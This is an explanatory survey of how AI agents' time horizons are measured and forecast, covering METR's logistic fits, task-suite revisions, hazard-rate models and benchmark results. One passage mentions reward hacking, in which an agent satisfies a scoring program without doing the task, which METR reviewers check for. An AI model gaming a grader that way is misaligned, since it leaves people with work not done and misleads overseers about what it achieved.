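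The closest thing to a direct measurement is a table of tool errors in *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had errors in 1.6% of its steps, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 0.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper kind of model, had the lowest rate at 0.3%. The table counts only tool calls that fail to execute, so it doesn't count a successful click on the wrong button as an error. An agent can also often retry a failed call. For both reasons, these rates don't give the value of p in pⁿ. The runs were also short, averaging 26 steps for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.

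Scores for whole tasks still fall with length. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), another computer-use benchmark, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and that no model completed more than 10% of those between 137 and 163 minutes. Partial progress holds up better. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which gave 15 frontier models long jobs at a command line, many runs kept gaining partial credit for hours without passing. A single pass-or-fail score at the end would count those runs as zero, but the steady rise in partial credit suggests that the agents' first mistakes were not fatal.

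Only *ExeWorldBench* (2026) plots a newer model's score against the number of steps. In this benchmark, models write code that simulates chains of physical events in a 3D scene. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short chains. The score dropped much less when the same model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents. A curve like this therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, lists separating their effects as one of the field's unsolved problems.

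## How are time horizons measured, and how well have their trends predicted progress?

METR's measurements of whole tasks go back much further than any measurements of single steps. They begin with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and METR was still adding models in November 2026. Forecasters can therefore compare what the trend predicted with what happened, which nobody can yet do for step-level curves.

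### From a set of tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest tasks are about as simple as looking up a fact. Harder ones include training a classifier and debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Every task has written instructions and an automatic way to score the result.

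To measure how long the tasks take people, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A typical task gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. According to Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen, METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

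METR then puts a model in a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a few practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main suite, within a limit on time and tokens. The original suite used about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and correct the scores where needed.

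Repeated runs of a task tend to end the same way, as they did for GPT-5. If runs were independent and the fitted curves were right, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but Fithian and Nguyen found that 83% were. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less evidence than one run of each of six tasks.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. Let p be the chance that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person time t. The model assumes that

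ln(p / (1 − p)) = β ln(h / t)

The left side is the log-odds of success. METR estimates two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the right side is zero and the agent has an even chance of success, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's own fit uses logarithms to base 2, which changes the value of β but not the curve. Only the ratio of h to t matters, so going from a 10-minute task to a 20-minute one lowers the log-odds of success as much as going from 10 hours to 20.

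Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take GPT-5 as an example. METR's August 2025 report gave it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so

25 = 137 × 0.25^(1/β)

Taking logarithms gives 1/β ≈ 1.23, or β ≈ 0.81. Given h and β, the curve predicts GPT-5's success on a task of any length.

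| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 12 hours 30 minutes | 20% |

The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5's 80% horizon is about 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so its 20% horizon has to be about 5.5 times longer than its 50% horizon, whether or not its results on very long tasks fit that pattern. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR points out that a model can therefore lower its 80% horizon by getting better at very long tasks. Suppose a new model matches GPT-5 on all but the longest tasks and solves a few more of those, and the fit gives it a 50% horizon of 150 minutes and a β of 0.6. Its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for GPT-5.

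METR says a more flexible curve would be better, and that it originally included the 80% horizon mainly as a check. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The method is weaker for the 80% horizon than for the 50% one, even though anyone who needs an agent to be reliable will care more about the 80% figure.

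### Why a horizon is not a running time

METR uses human time as a scale of difficulty because it is easier to understand than an abstract score. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent that worked four times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in three. An agent with a one-hour horizon could still run all weekend on a long list of short, separate jobs.

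METR bases its task lengths on how long the work takes people it hires, who have never seen the code before. It compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert who knew the project would need. An eight-hour horizon would then correspond to less than a day's work for someone who has been on the team for years.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of by automatic tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the metric, had already reported much lower performance on "messier" tasks.

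Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for software, competition mathematics and scientific questions. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If both doubled every four months, computer use would trail software by roughly two years. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR doubted that the metric made sense for questions about videos, because a video's length is a poor predictor of how hard it is to answer a question about it.

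### The record from 2019 to early 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long and followed a similar trend. METR thought these results helped explain why models that did so well on benchmarks were not more useful at work. The best models could do some tasks that took experts hours, but could reliably complete only those that took a few minutes.

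METR's original report included tentative evidence that progress might have sped up in 2024, from one doubling every seven months to one every three to five, but only six models supported that estimate. When Kwa and colleagues left out the shortest tasks and looked only at 2023 to 2025, they found a growth rate within 11% of the long-run rate. More evidence was available by August 2025. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025 and 185 days in 2024, compared with a historical figure of around 210 days.

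In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows some of these estimates, along with one for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

| Model | Release | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval (1.1) |
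|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
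| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not measured | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5 did not change between the two measurements, but its measured horizon rose by 55%. The horizon of the first version of GPT-4 fell by 35%. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, the trend line became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. For the whole period since 2019, it stayed at about 196 days, but that comparison reuses the old figures for the three earliest models.

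METR changed its testing software at the same time, which could have caused some of the change. To check, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes under one and 270 under the other. The differences were larger for some other models, but not all in the same direction, and METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Replacing some of the tasks therefore shortened the measured doubling time by about a fifth, even though the models were the same.

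In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

### When the tasks ran out

The new suite was too easy within weeks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it "nearly saturated". To find the 50% point with any precision, METR needs a good number of tasks that the agent usually completes and a good number that it usually fails. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once, and 4 reliably.

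Because so few tasks are beyond the agent's ability, the data show how low the horizon could be better than how high it could be. The interval for Opus 4.6 is therefore lopsided, running from a little less than half the estimate to five and a half times it. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

The lower end, 5.3 hours, is about the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5, but the intervals make progress between the two models look less certain than it is. METR's intervals reflect how much the results might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and both models faced mostly the same ones. If the long tasks were unusually easy, both estimates would be too high. The intervals are therefore a better guide to how far the absolute numbers might be wrong than to whether one model is better than another.

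On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned about measurements above 16 hours. Above that length, a forecaster could not tell a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

### The update of November 2026

METR updated its chart on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the new version includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

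A shortage of long tasks is no longer the only difficulty. METR also tested models on work that a program cannot score, and the results were weaker. In one test, METR's researchers graded new AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are also improving at this kind of work. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But these grades can't be converted into hours, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

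One likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The tasks in METR's original suite are scored automatically, so the trend comes from the kind of work that training improves most. Anyone who uses the trend to forecast other work has to assume that the gains carry over.

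### Two re-analyses of the chart

Fithian and Nguyen questioned the formula's assumption that equal ratios of human time mean equal increases in difficulty. They kept METR's data but let difficulty rise faster over some task lengths than others, provided it never fell. A more elaborate version also gave each task its own difficulty, so two one-hour tasks could differ in difficulty. They fitted each statistical model on four-fifths of the task families and tested its predictions on the rest, repeating this until every family had been in the test set. Both of their models beat a logistic baseline on all 12 accuracy measures.

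The curve they found is close to a straight line, except for the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. In the older part of METR's chart, the step from a model with a 4-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon therefore looks like almost two doublings, even though the second model was only slightly more capable. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction barely changes the recent trend.

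They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure ability better than it measures task length in human hours. That would make it more reliable for judging whether progress is steady than for predicting when an agent will be able to do a month's work.

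The flat stretch matters for forecasts because there could be another one at longer task lengths. The tasks in the data stop at about 30 hours, and Fithian and Nguyen see no reason in principle why longer ones should stay on the line. If 300-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 30-hour tasks, a small gain in ability would increase horizons tenfold. If difficulty rose more steeply, horizons would stall even though the models kept improving at the same pace.

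The other re-analysis concerns the human completion times. METR's fit treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may be a guess or an estimate from only a couple of successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November 29 post, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

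METR's average human completion time includes only people who finished the task. Those who gave up would presumably have needed longer, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR itself worries about the opposite bias, that the horizons are too long because its contractors don't know the code and so work slowly.

Errors in METR's estimates of task length affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. An error changes the slope only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error of this kind but could not test it without more data from METR. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were better at their jobs, METR would have underestimated the length of those tasks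 relative to the easier ones. The horizons of the newest models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

For a forecaster, an error in the level of the time horizon is less serious than an error in its doubling time. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, an error in the level by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which agents reach any given horizon by about five months. An error in the doubling time causes larger shifts for later dates.

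### How the trend did as a forecast

The seven-month doubling trend was much too slow. Extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon in February 2025, it implies a horizon of about 8 hours at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours in February 2026, a level the trend would not have reached until April 2027.

On January 14, 2026, Cotra published a forecast of time horizons at the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by year-end. Because growth seemed to have sped up, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 was released within weeks, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached 24 hours by September. The median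 would still have been too low if the true figure in February was 5.3 hours, the bottom of the estimate's interval, because a 131-day doubling time would have brought the horizon to 24 hours in November.

By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. The table shows how much the projected horizon depends on the assumed doubling time. Each row extends a measured horizon to the end of December 2026.

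| Starting point | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56 minutes | 7 months (since 2019) | 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 7 months (since 2019) | 19 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 131 days (since 2023) | 43 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 89 days (since 2024) | 118 hours |

METR published all three doubling times in January 2026, and they produce forecasts that differ by a factor of six in less than a year. Cotra's revised guess is close to the forecast from the fastest doubling time, while the first median was close to the forecast from the slowest.

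Some indirect evidence suggests that, for METR's kind of task, Cotra's original range was too low and the revised guess was about right. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a reconstruction that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons. For September 1, 2026, it gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, the 50% horizon was above 130 hours. Nobody measured that directly, and Naam cites the reconstruction as an example of how far such charts have diverged from what OpenAI and Google observe in their own work.

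Some forecasts of faster growth were too high. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post noted that the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 ended that year with a 50% horizon of a little over five hours, so its 80% horizon must have been well short of four. Forecasts of a slowdown are harder to judge. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of the computing budget and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially, but this doesn't rule out a slowdown, since growth can remain exponential at a slower rate.

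The exponential shape has held up better than any particular growth rate. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, suspects that the shape is close to a tautology. The logistic fit works on a logarithmic scale, so each additional task a model solves tends to multiply its horizon instead of adding a fixed number of minutes. METR also concentrates on models it expects to push the frontier, and developers are trying to improve at this type of task. This is a fair warning about how smooth the line looks. But the fit does not use release dates, as Fithian and Nguyen point out, so it does not make models solve more tasks at a steady rate. They treat the exponential growth as an observation, and it could have stopped.

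The data provide little evidence about whether the trend will continue. METR compared three curves using AI models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Moss later fitted four plausible trends to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that they matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

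A forecast a few months ahead depends more on using a recent doubling time than on which of these curves is right. Further ahead, the time horizon may stop being a useful metric. Cotra points out that few jobs are a year long in the way that fixing one bug is an hour long, because most large projects are made up of smaller ones that a team can divide up. If nearly all large projects are like this, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others, and a longer horizon would add little. Cotra doubts that it will work so neatly, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that need no shared understanding might itself be a two-month task.

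## Do agents fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer?

METR concentrates on the 50% time horizon because it can estimate that horizon most reliably, but few people would leave an agent alone with work it gets wrong half the time. Converting a 50% horizon into a 99% horizon requires an assumption about whether the hazard stays constant, rises or falls as tasks get longer. Ord proposed a constant hazard in 2025 but abandoned the idea in early 2026. Later work questions whether METR's data can show how the hazard changes during a task.

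### From a half-life to a falling hazard

If an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of work a human would need for the task, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. In May 2025 Ord compared exponential curves with METR's results for six agents. They fitted some agents better than METR's logistic curves and others worse, and did about as well overall with one parameter instead of two. A constant hazard also implies that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought was within the margin of error.

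Ord took the fit as a sign that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. But he compared the curves only by eye, and he asked for a formal statistical test.

A constant hazard fits people less well than it fits agents. METR's human contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at repairing their earlier mistakes. Ord also offered another explanation, that the graph averages people of different ability. The weaker ones fail on fairly short tasks, and the successes on long tasks come mostly from the stronger ones, so the average falls more slowly than any one person's curve.

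Gus Hamilton ran a formal test in January 2026, using the Weibull model, a standard survival curve with one extra parameter:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and s is the length at which the success rate has fallen to 37%. The shape, k, determines how the hazard changes as t grows. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. If k is below 1, the hazard falls. At k = 0.6, it drops by about a quarter every time t doubles. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine that wears out.

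Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every agent, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A Weibull curve can always fit at least as well as an exponential one, which is a special case of it, but Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

Ord describes the agents' values as clustered around 0.6, while Zhao gives Hamilton's range for the strongest models as 0.6 to 0.9. The values changed little over the years. Newer models had a lower hazard at every length, but their hazard still fell with length at about the same rate.

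That is consistent with METR's original finding that 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same pace, every 212 and 213 days. In the web version of the 2025 essay, Ord argues that dividing the hazard by some factor at all lengths multiplies every horizon by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve. This is exact only for a constant hazard. In a Weibull model with k = 0.6, halving the hazard everywhere multiplies every horizon by about 3.2, and doubling the horizons requires cutting the hazard by only about a third. If the hazard does fall with task length, a given improvement in reliability therefore extends an agent's horizon further than it would under a constant hazard.

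### A 10-hour horizon under three curves

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours. For a Weibull curve with a 50% horizon of h, the horizon at success rate p is

p-horizon = h × (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/k)

When p is 0.99, the fraction in brackets is 0.0145. If k is 1, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 × 10 hours, or about 9 minutes. If k is 0.6, the exponent is 1.67. Raising 0.0145 to that power gives 0.00086, so the horizon is about 30 seconds. The last column of the table uses METR's logistic curve with a slope, β, of 1.

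| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 30 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 50% horizon | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Success at 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success at 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Success at 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

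All three agents fail half of their 10-hour tasks, but a falling hazard makes an agent more likely to succeed on very long tasks and less reliable on short ones. Likewise, if people have a lower k than an agent but the same 50% horizon, they do better than the agent on the longest tasks and worse on the shortest.

The choice of curve also changes the forecast of when agents will become reliable. If horizons double every 131 days and the shape of the curve stays the same, this agent's successors will reach a 99% horizon of 10 hours in about 2.2 years under a constant hazard, 2.4 years under the logistic curve and 3.7 years under the Weibull. Uncertainty about k matters nearly as much. At k = 0.9, the upper end of Zhao's range, the 99% horizon would be about 5 minutes instead of 30 seconds.

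The gap was larger on METR's data than in this example. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic curve's, although the logistic fitted only slightly better. Ord leans towards the Weibull as the more plausible model before seeing any data, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

METR estimates in its January 2026 note on limitations that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths to measure a 99% horizon directly. Even then, the measurement would not be very precise. An agent that really fails 1% of such tasks would fail about three of the 300, which is compatible with any true failure rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero.

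### METR's comparison of curves

In a note METR published on March 20, 2026, the statistician Alexander Barry tried eleven alternatives to the usual logistic curve, including Hamilton's Weibull. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. If models succeed on 90% of tasks where a steep curve predicts 99.9%, the fitting procedure penalizes the steep curve so heavily that the best fit is a shallower one. The shallower curve puts the 50% horizon too high and the 80% horizon too low.

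Barry showed how strong this effect is by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only turned failures into passes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

One alternative, a "reliability ceiling", multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that a model always has at least a 0.5% chance of failure. Barry based the number loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. Applying this ceiling to the logistic column of the table above would lower the 50% horizon from 10 hours to 9.9, and the 99% horizon from 6 minutes to 3. With a ceiling of 0.99, there would be no 99% horizon. Whether agents sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to a task's length therefore matters more at 99% than the choice between a constant hazard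 and a logistic curve.

Other reasonable choices of curve lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The new estimates mostly stayed within METR's published intervals. The choice of tasks could matter as much as the choice of curve. When Barry left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to a little over seven hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

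Barry tested each curve by removing one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to a model's other results, and checking its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all the models predicted best. The Weibull and most of the other logistic versions were slightly worse, and did about as well as each other. When Fithian and Nguyen repeated the comparison, the shared slope beat METR's usual method on 11 of their 12 measures.

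The data do not favour a Weibull-type falling hazard over METR's own curve, but they suggest that differences in slope between models are mostly noise. Ord was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of k for Claude Opus 4.5 was much like those for other agents, when the model's excellent 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon should mean a low, more human k. Noise may explain this, because with so few tasks, one model's 80% horizon can be too high or too low by chance.

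Errors in the human times affect the slope too, by flattening the success curve and making the hazard seem to fall faster than it does. If a task recorded as eight hours really takes two, an agent that completes it gets credit for an eight-hour task. Barry estimated that 80% of individual contractors' times are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. He tried to correct for these errors by adding more noise, seeing how the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to no noise. Under four different curves, Opus 4.6's corrected 50% horizon was between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, and its 80% horizon between 74 and 90 minutes. The curves agree much better after the correction, though Barry warns that the correction is very uncertain.

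### Does the hazard fall during a run?

In medicine, survival analysis usually follows the same patients over time and records when each one dies. METR's data record only the length of each task and whether each run passed or failed, not when it failed. Hamilton's fit therefore infers the hazard at hour three by comparing three-hour tasks with different, slightly longer ones. Failure could become less likely per extra hour because an agent becomes more reliable as it works, or because the tasks are a mixture of ones it can do and ones it can't.

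Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy for it, with a 99% success rate per step, and half are hard, with a 30% rate. The hazard, or chance of failure per step, is constant within each task, at 1% for easy tasks and 70% for hard ones. Average success is about 46% on tasks of 8 steps and 18% on tasks of 100 steps. Raising the average success rate per step, 64.5%, to the 8th and 100th powers instead gives 3% and almost zero.

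To that person, the hazard would seem to fall steeply. On the first step the agent fails 35.5% of the time. By the second step many of the hard tasks have already failed, and the hazard among the rest is 17%. By the fifth step it is 1.6%, because more than 99% of the runs still going are on easy tasks, even though the agent's hazard on each task has not changed. Ord warned in a footnote to his 2025 essay that averaging tasks with different constant hazards would make the hazard appear to decline.

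METR's tasks are a mixture of this kind. METR found that GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. Chains of related work can show the same pattern. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents carry out sequences of dependent operations on simulated software services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of segments attempted separately. If failures were independent, it would complete 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. A model that handled the early segments in a simulated world tended to handle the later ones as well. Part of the gap also comes from the grading, which checks only the final segment and the earlier results that matter for it, so an agent can make a harmless mistake along the way and still pass.

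Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can exactly reproduce any logistic horizon curve with a slope β of at most 1, and any Weibull curve with k of at most 1. Mixing tasks of different difficulty can only flatten a curve, so under the usual assumptions the k fitted to all tasks together is a lower limit on the k within each task. A fitted k of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls within each task (k = 0.8, for example), stays constant, or rises. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had constant hazards but varied in difficulty, the Weibull fit gave k = 0.53, lower than the value that had convinced Ord.

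A mixture of constant hazards can produce an agent's success curve only if β is at most 1. In METR's model, this means the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's published horizons of 25 and 137 minutes easily meet that condition, but METR calculated them before correcting a regularization mistake that had made the curves too shallow. Zhao's fit to that release of the data puts β slightly above 1 for GPT-5 and o3, so a mixture of constant hazards cannot produce those fitted curves.

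The spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length has also caused a dispute about 80% horizons. Moss distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a task drawn at random. Their 80% horizons differ greatly because, at that level, unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's model gives a horizon of about 21 minutes for the average task and less than one minute for the random one. METR's estimate is 15 minutes.

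METR researchers replied in the comments that their curve already uses all the tasks of a given length, so it is closer to the random-task version. Moss conceded that the original description of METR's method was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The disagreement is probably partly because Moss's model treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

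### What repeated runs can add

Repeated attempts at each task can help distinguish a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards from a hazard that changes within tasks. If the hazard within each task is constant, completing a one-hour task twice in a row is exactly as hard as completing one two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours' worth of steps without a failure. The chance that two runs both succeed at some length should therefore equal the single-run success rate at twice that length. The two-run rate will be higher than this if the hazard rises within tasks, because two short runs are then easier than one long one, and lower if the hazard falls.

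GPT-5 passed roughly a third of the tasks near its horizon on every run and had mixed results on another third. If the tasks with mixed results have an even chance of success, two runs of a randomly chosen task near the horizon both succeed about 42% of the time (a third, plus a quarter of another third). If each task had a constant hazard, GPT-5's success rate at twice its horizon would also be about 42%, but it is about 36% on the curve METR originally published. This suggests a rising hazard, with k around 1.7. But METR runs each task only a handful of times, and a task that GPT-5 passed every time could still have a true success rate of 90%, which would make the 42% too high.

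Zhao estimated k using all of METR's public data on individual runs. The typical estimate was about 1.5 for the 20 models with enough data in Time Horizon 1.1. None of the hundreds of model-by-model estimates in the main analysis showed a clearly falling hazard. Nine of the ten strongest models had a clearly rising hazard, but none of the ten did when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

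Two other analyses that Zhao describes support the same conclusion. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. If hazards were constant within tasks, it would be four times shorter. An anonymous paper under review also estimates k above 1 after allowing for differences between tasks, and calls the declining hazard "a pooling artefact".

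These estimates assume that runs of the same task are independent. If a whole batch of runs fails because a server was down, those runs have the same result for a reason unrelated to difficulty, and the estimate of k is too high. Zhao found no clear sign of this when comparing runs launched at different times, but the test would usually have missed a moderate effect.

Calling any of this a rising hazard assumes that a ten-hour task is a one-hour task that continues for nine more hours. But a ten-hour task may be harder from its first minute, with a larger codebase to read and a vaguer goal. If difficulty grows faster than length, end-of-task results look the same as those of an agent that gets worse as it works. Zhao proves that no statistical method can distinguish these explanations using pass-or-fail results, except when the results contradict the assumption outright, as they would if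 agents did better on longer tasks.

The arithmetic chains described earlier show that the distinction matters in practice. Qwen3-8B did worse on the same 24 steps when more steps followed. In one version, among runs that were correct through step 18, it failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% when the chain ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when the chain continued to step 48. The effect was larger for gpt-oss-20b, which got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points more often when they were the whole task than when the task had 96 steps. These tasks are synthetic and involve no tools, so they don't show how large the effect is in METR's tasks.

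### Why accuracy can fall in a run while the pooled hazard falls

Direct measurements have found that accuracy drops as a run goes on. The pooled hazard can still fall, because the pool mixes easy and hard tasks. If the hazard on the easy tasks in the earlier example doubles from 1% to 2% after step 50, the pooled hazard still falls from 35.5% on the first step to 2% at the end, even though the hazard doesn't fall within any single task.

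Zhao's chains give evidence about how the hazard changes within a run, without comparing tasks of different lengths. If the hazard were constant within each chain, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. Qwen3-8B's success rate was about 50 percentage points below that in the first experiment, and the gap was larger in later ones. On chains of 96 steps, gpt-oss-20b fell 13 points short. The hazard therefore rose in the second half of at least some chains. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task.

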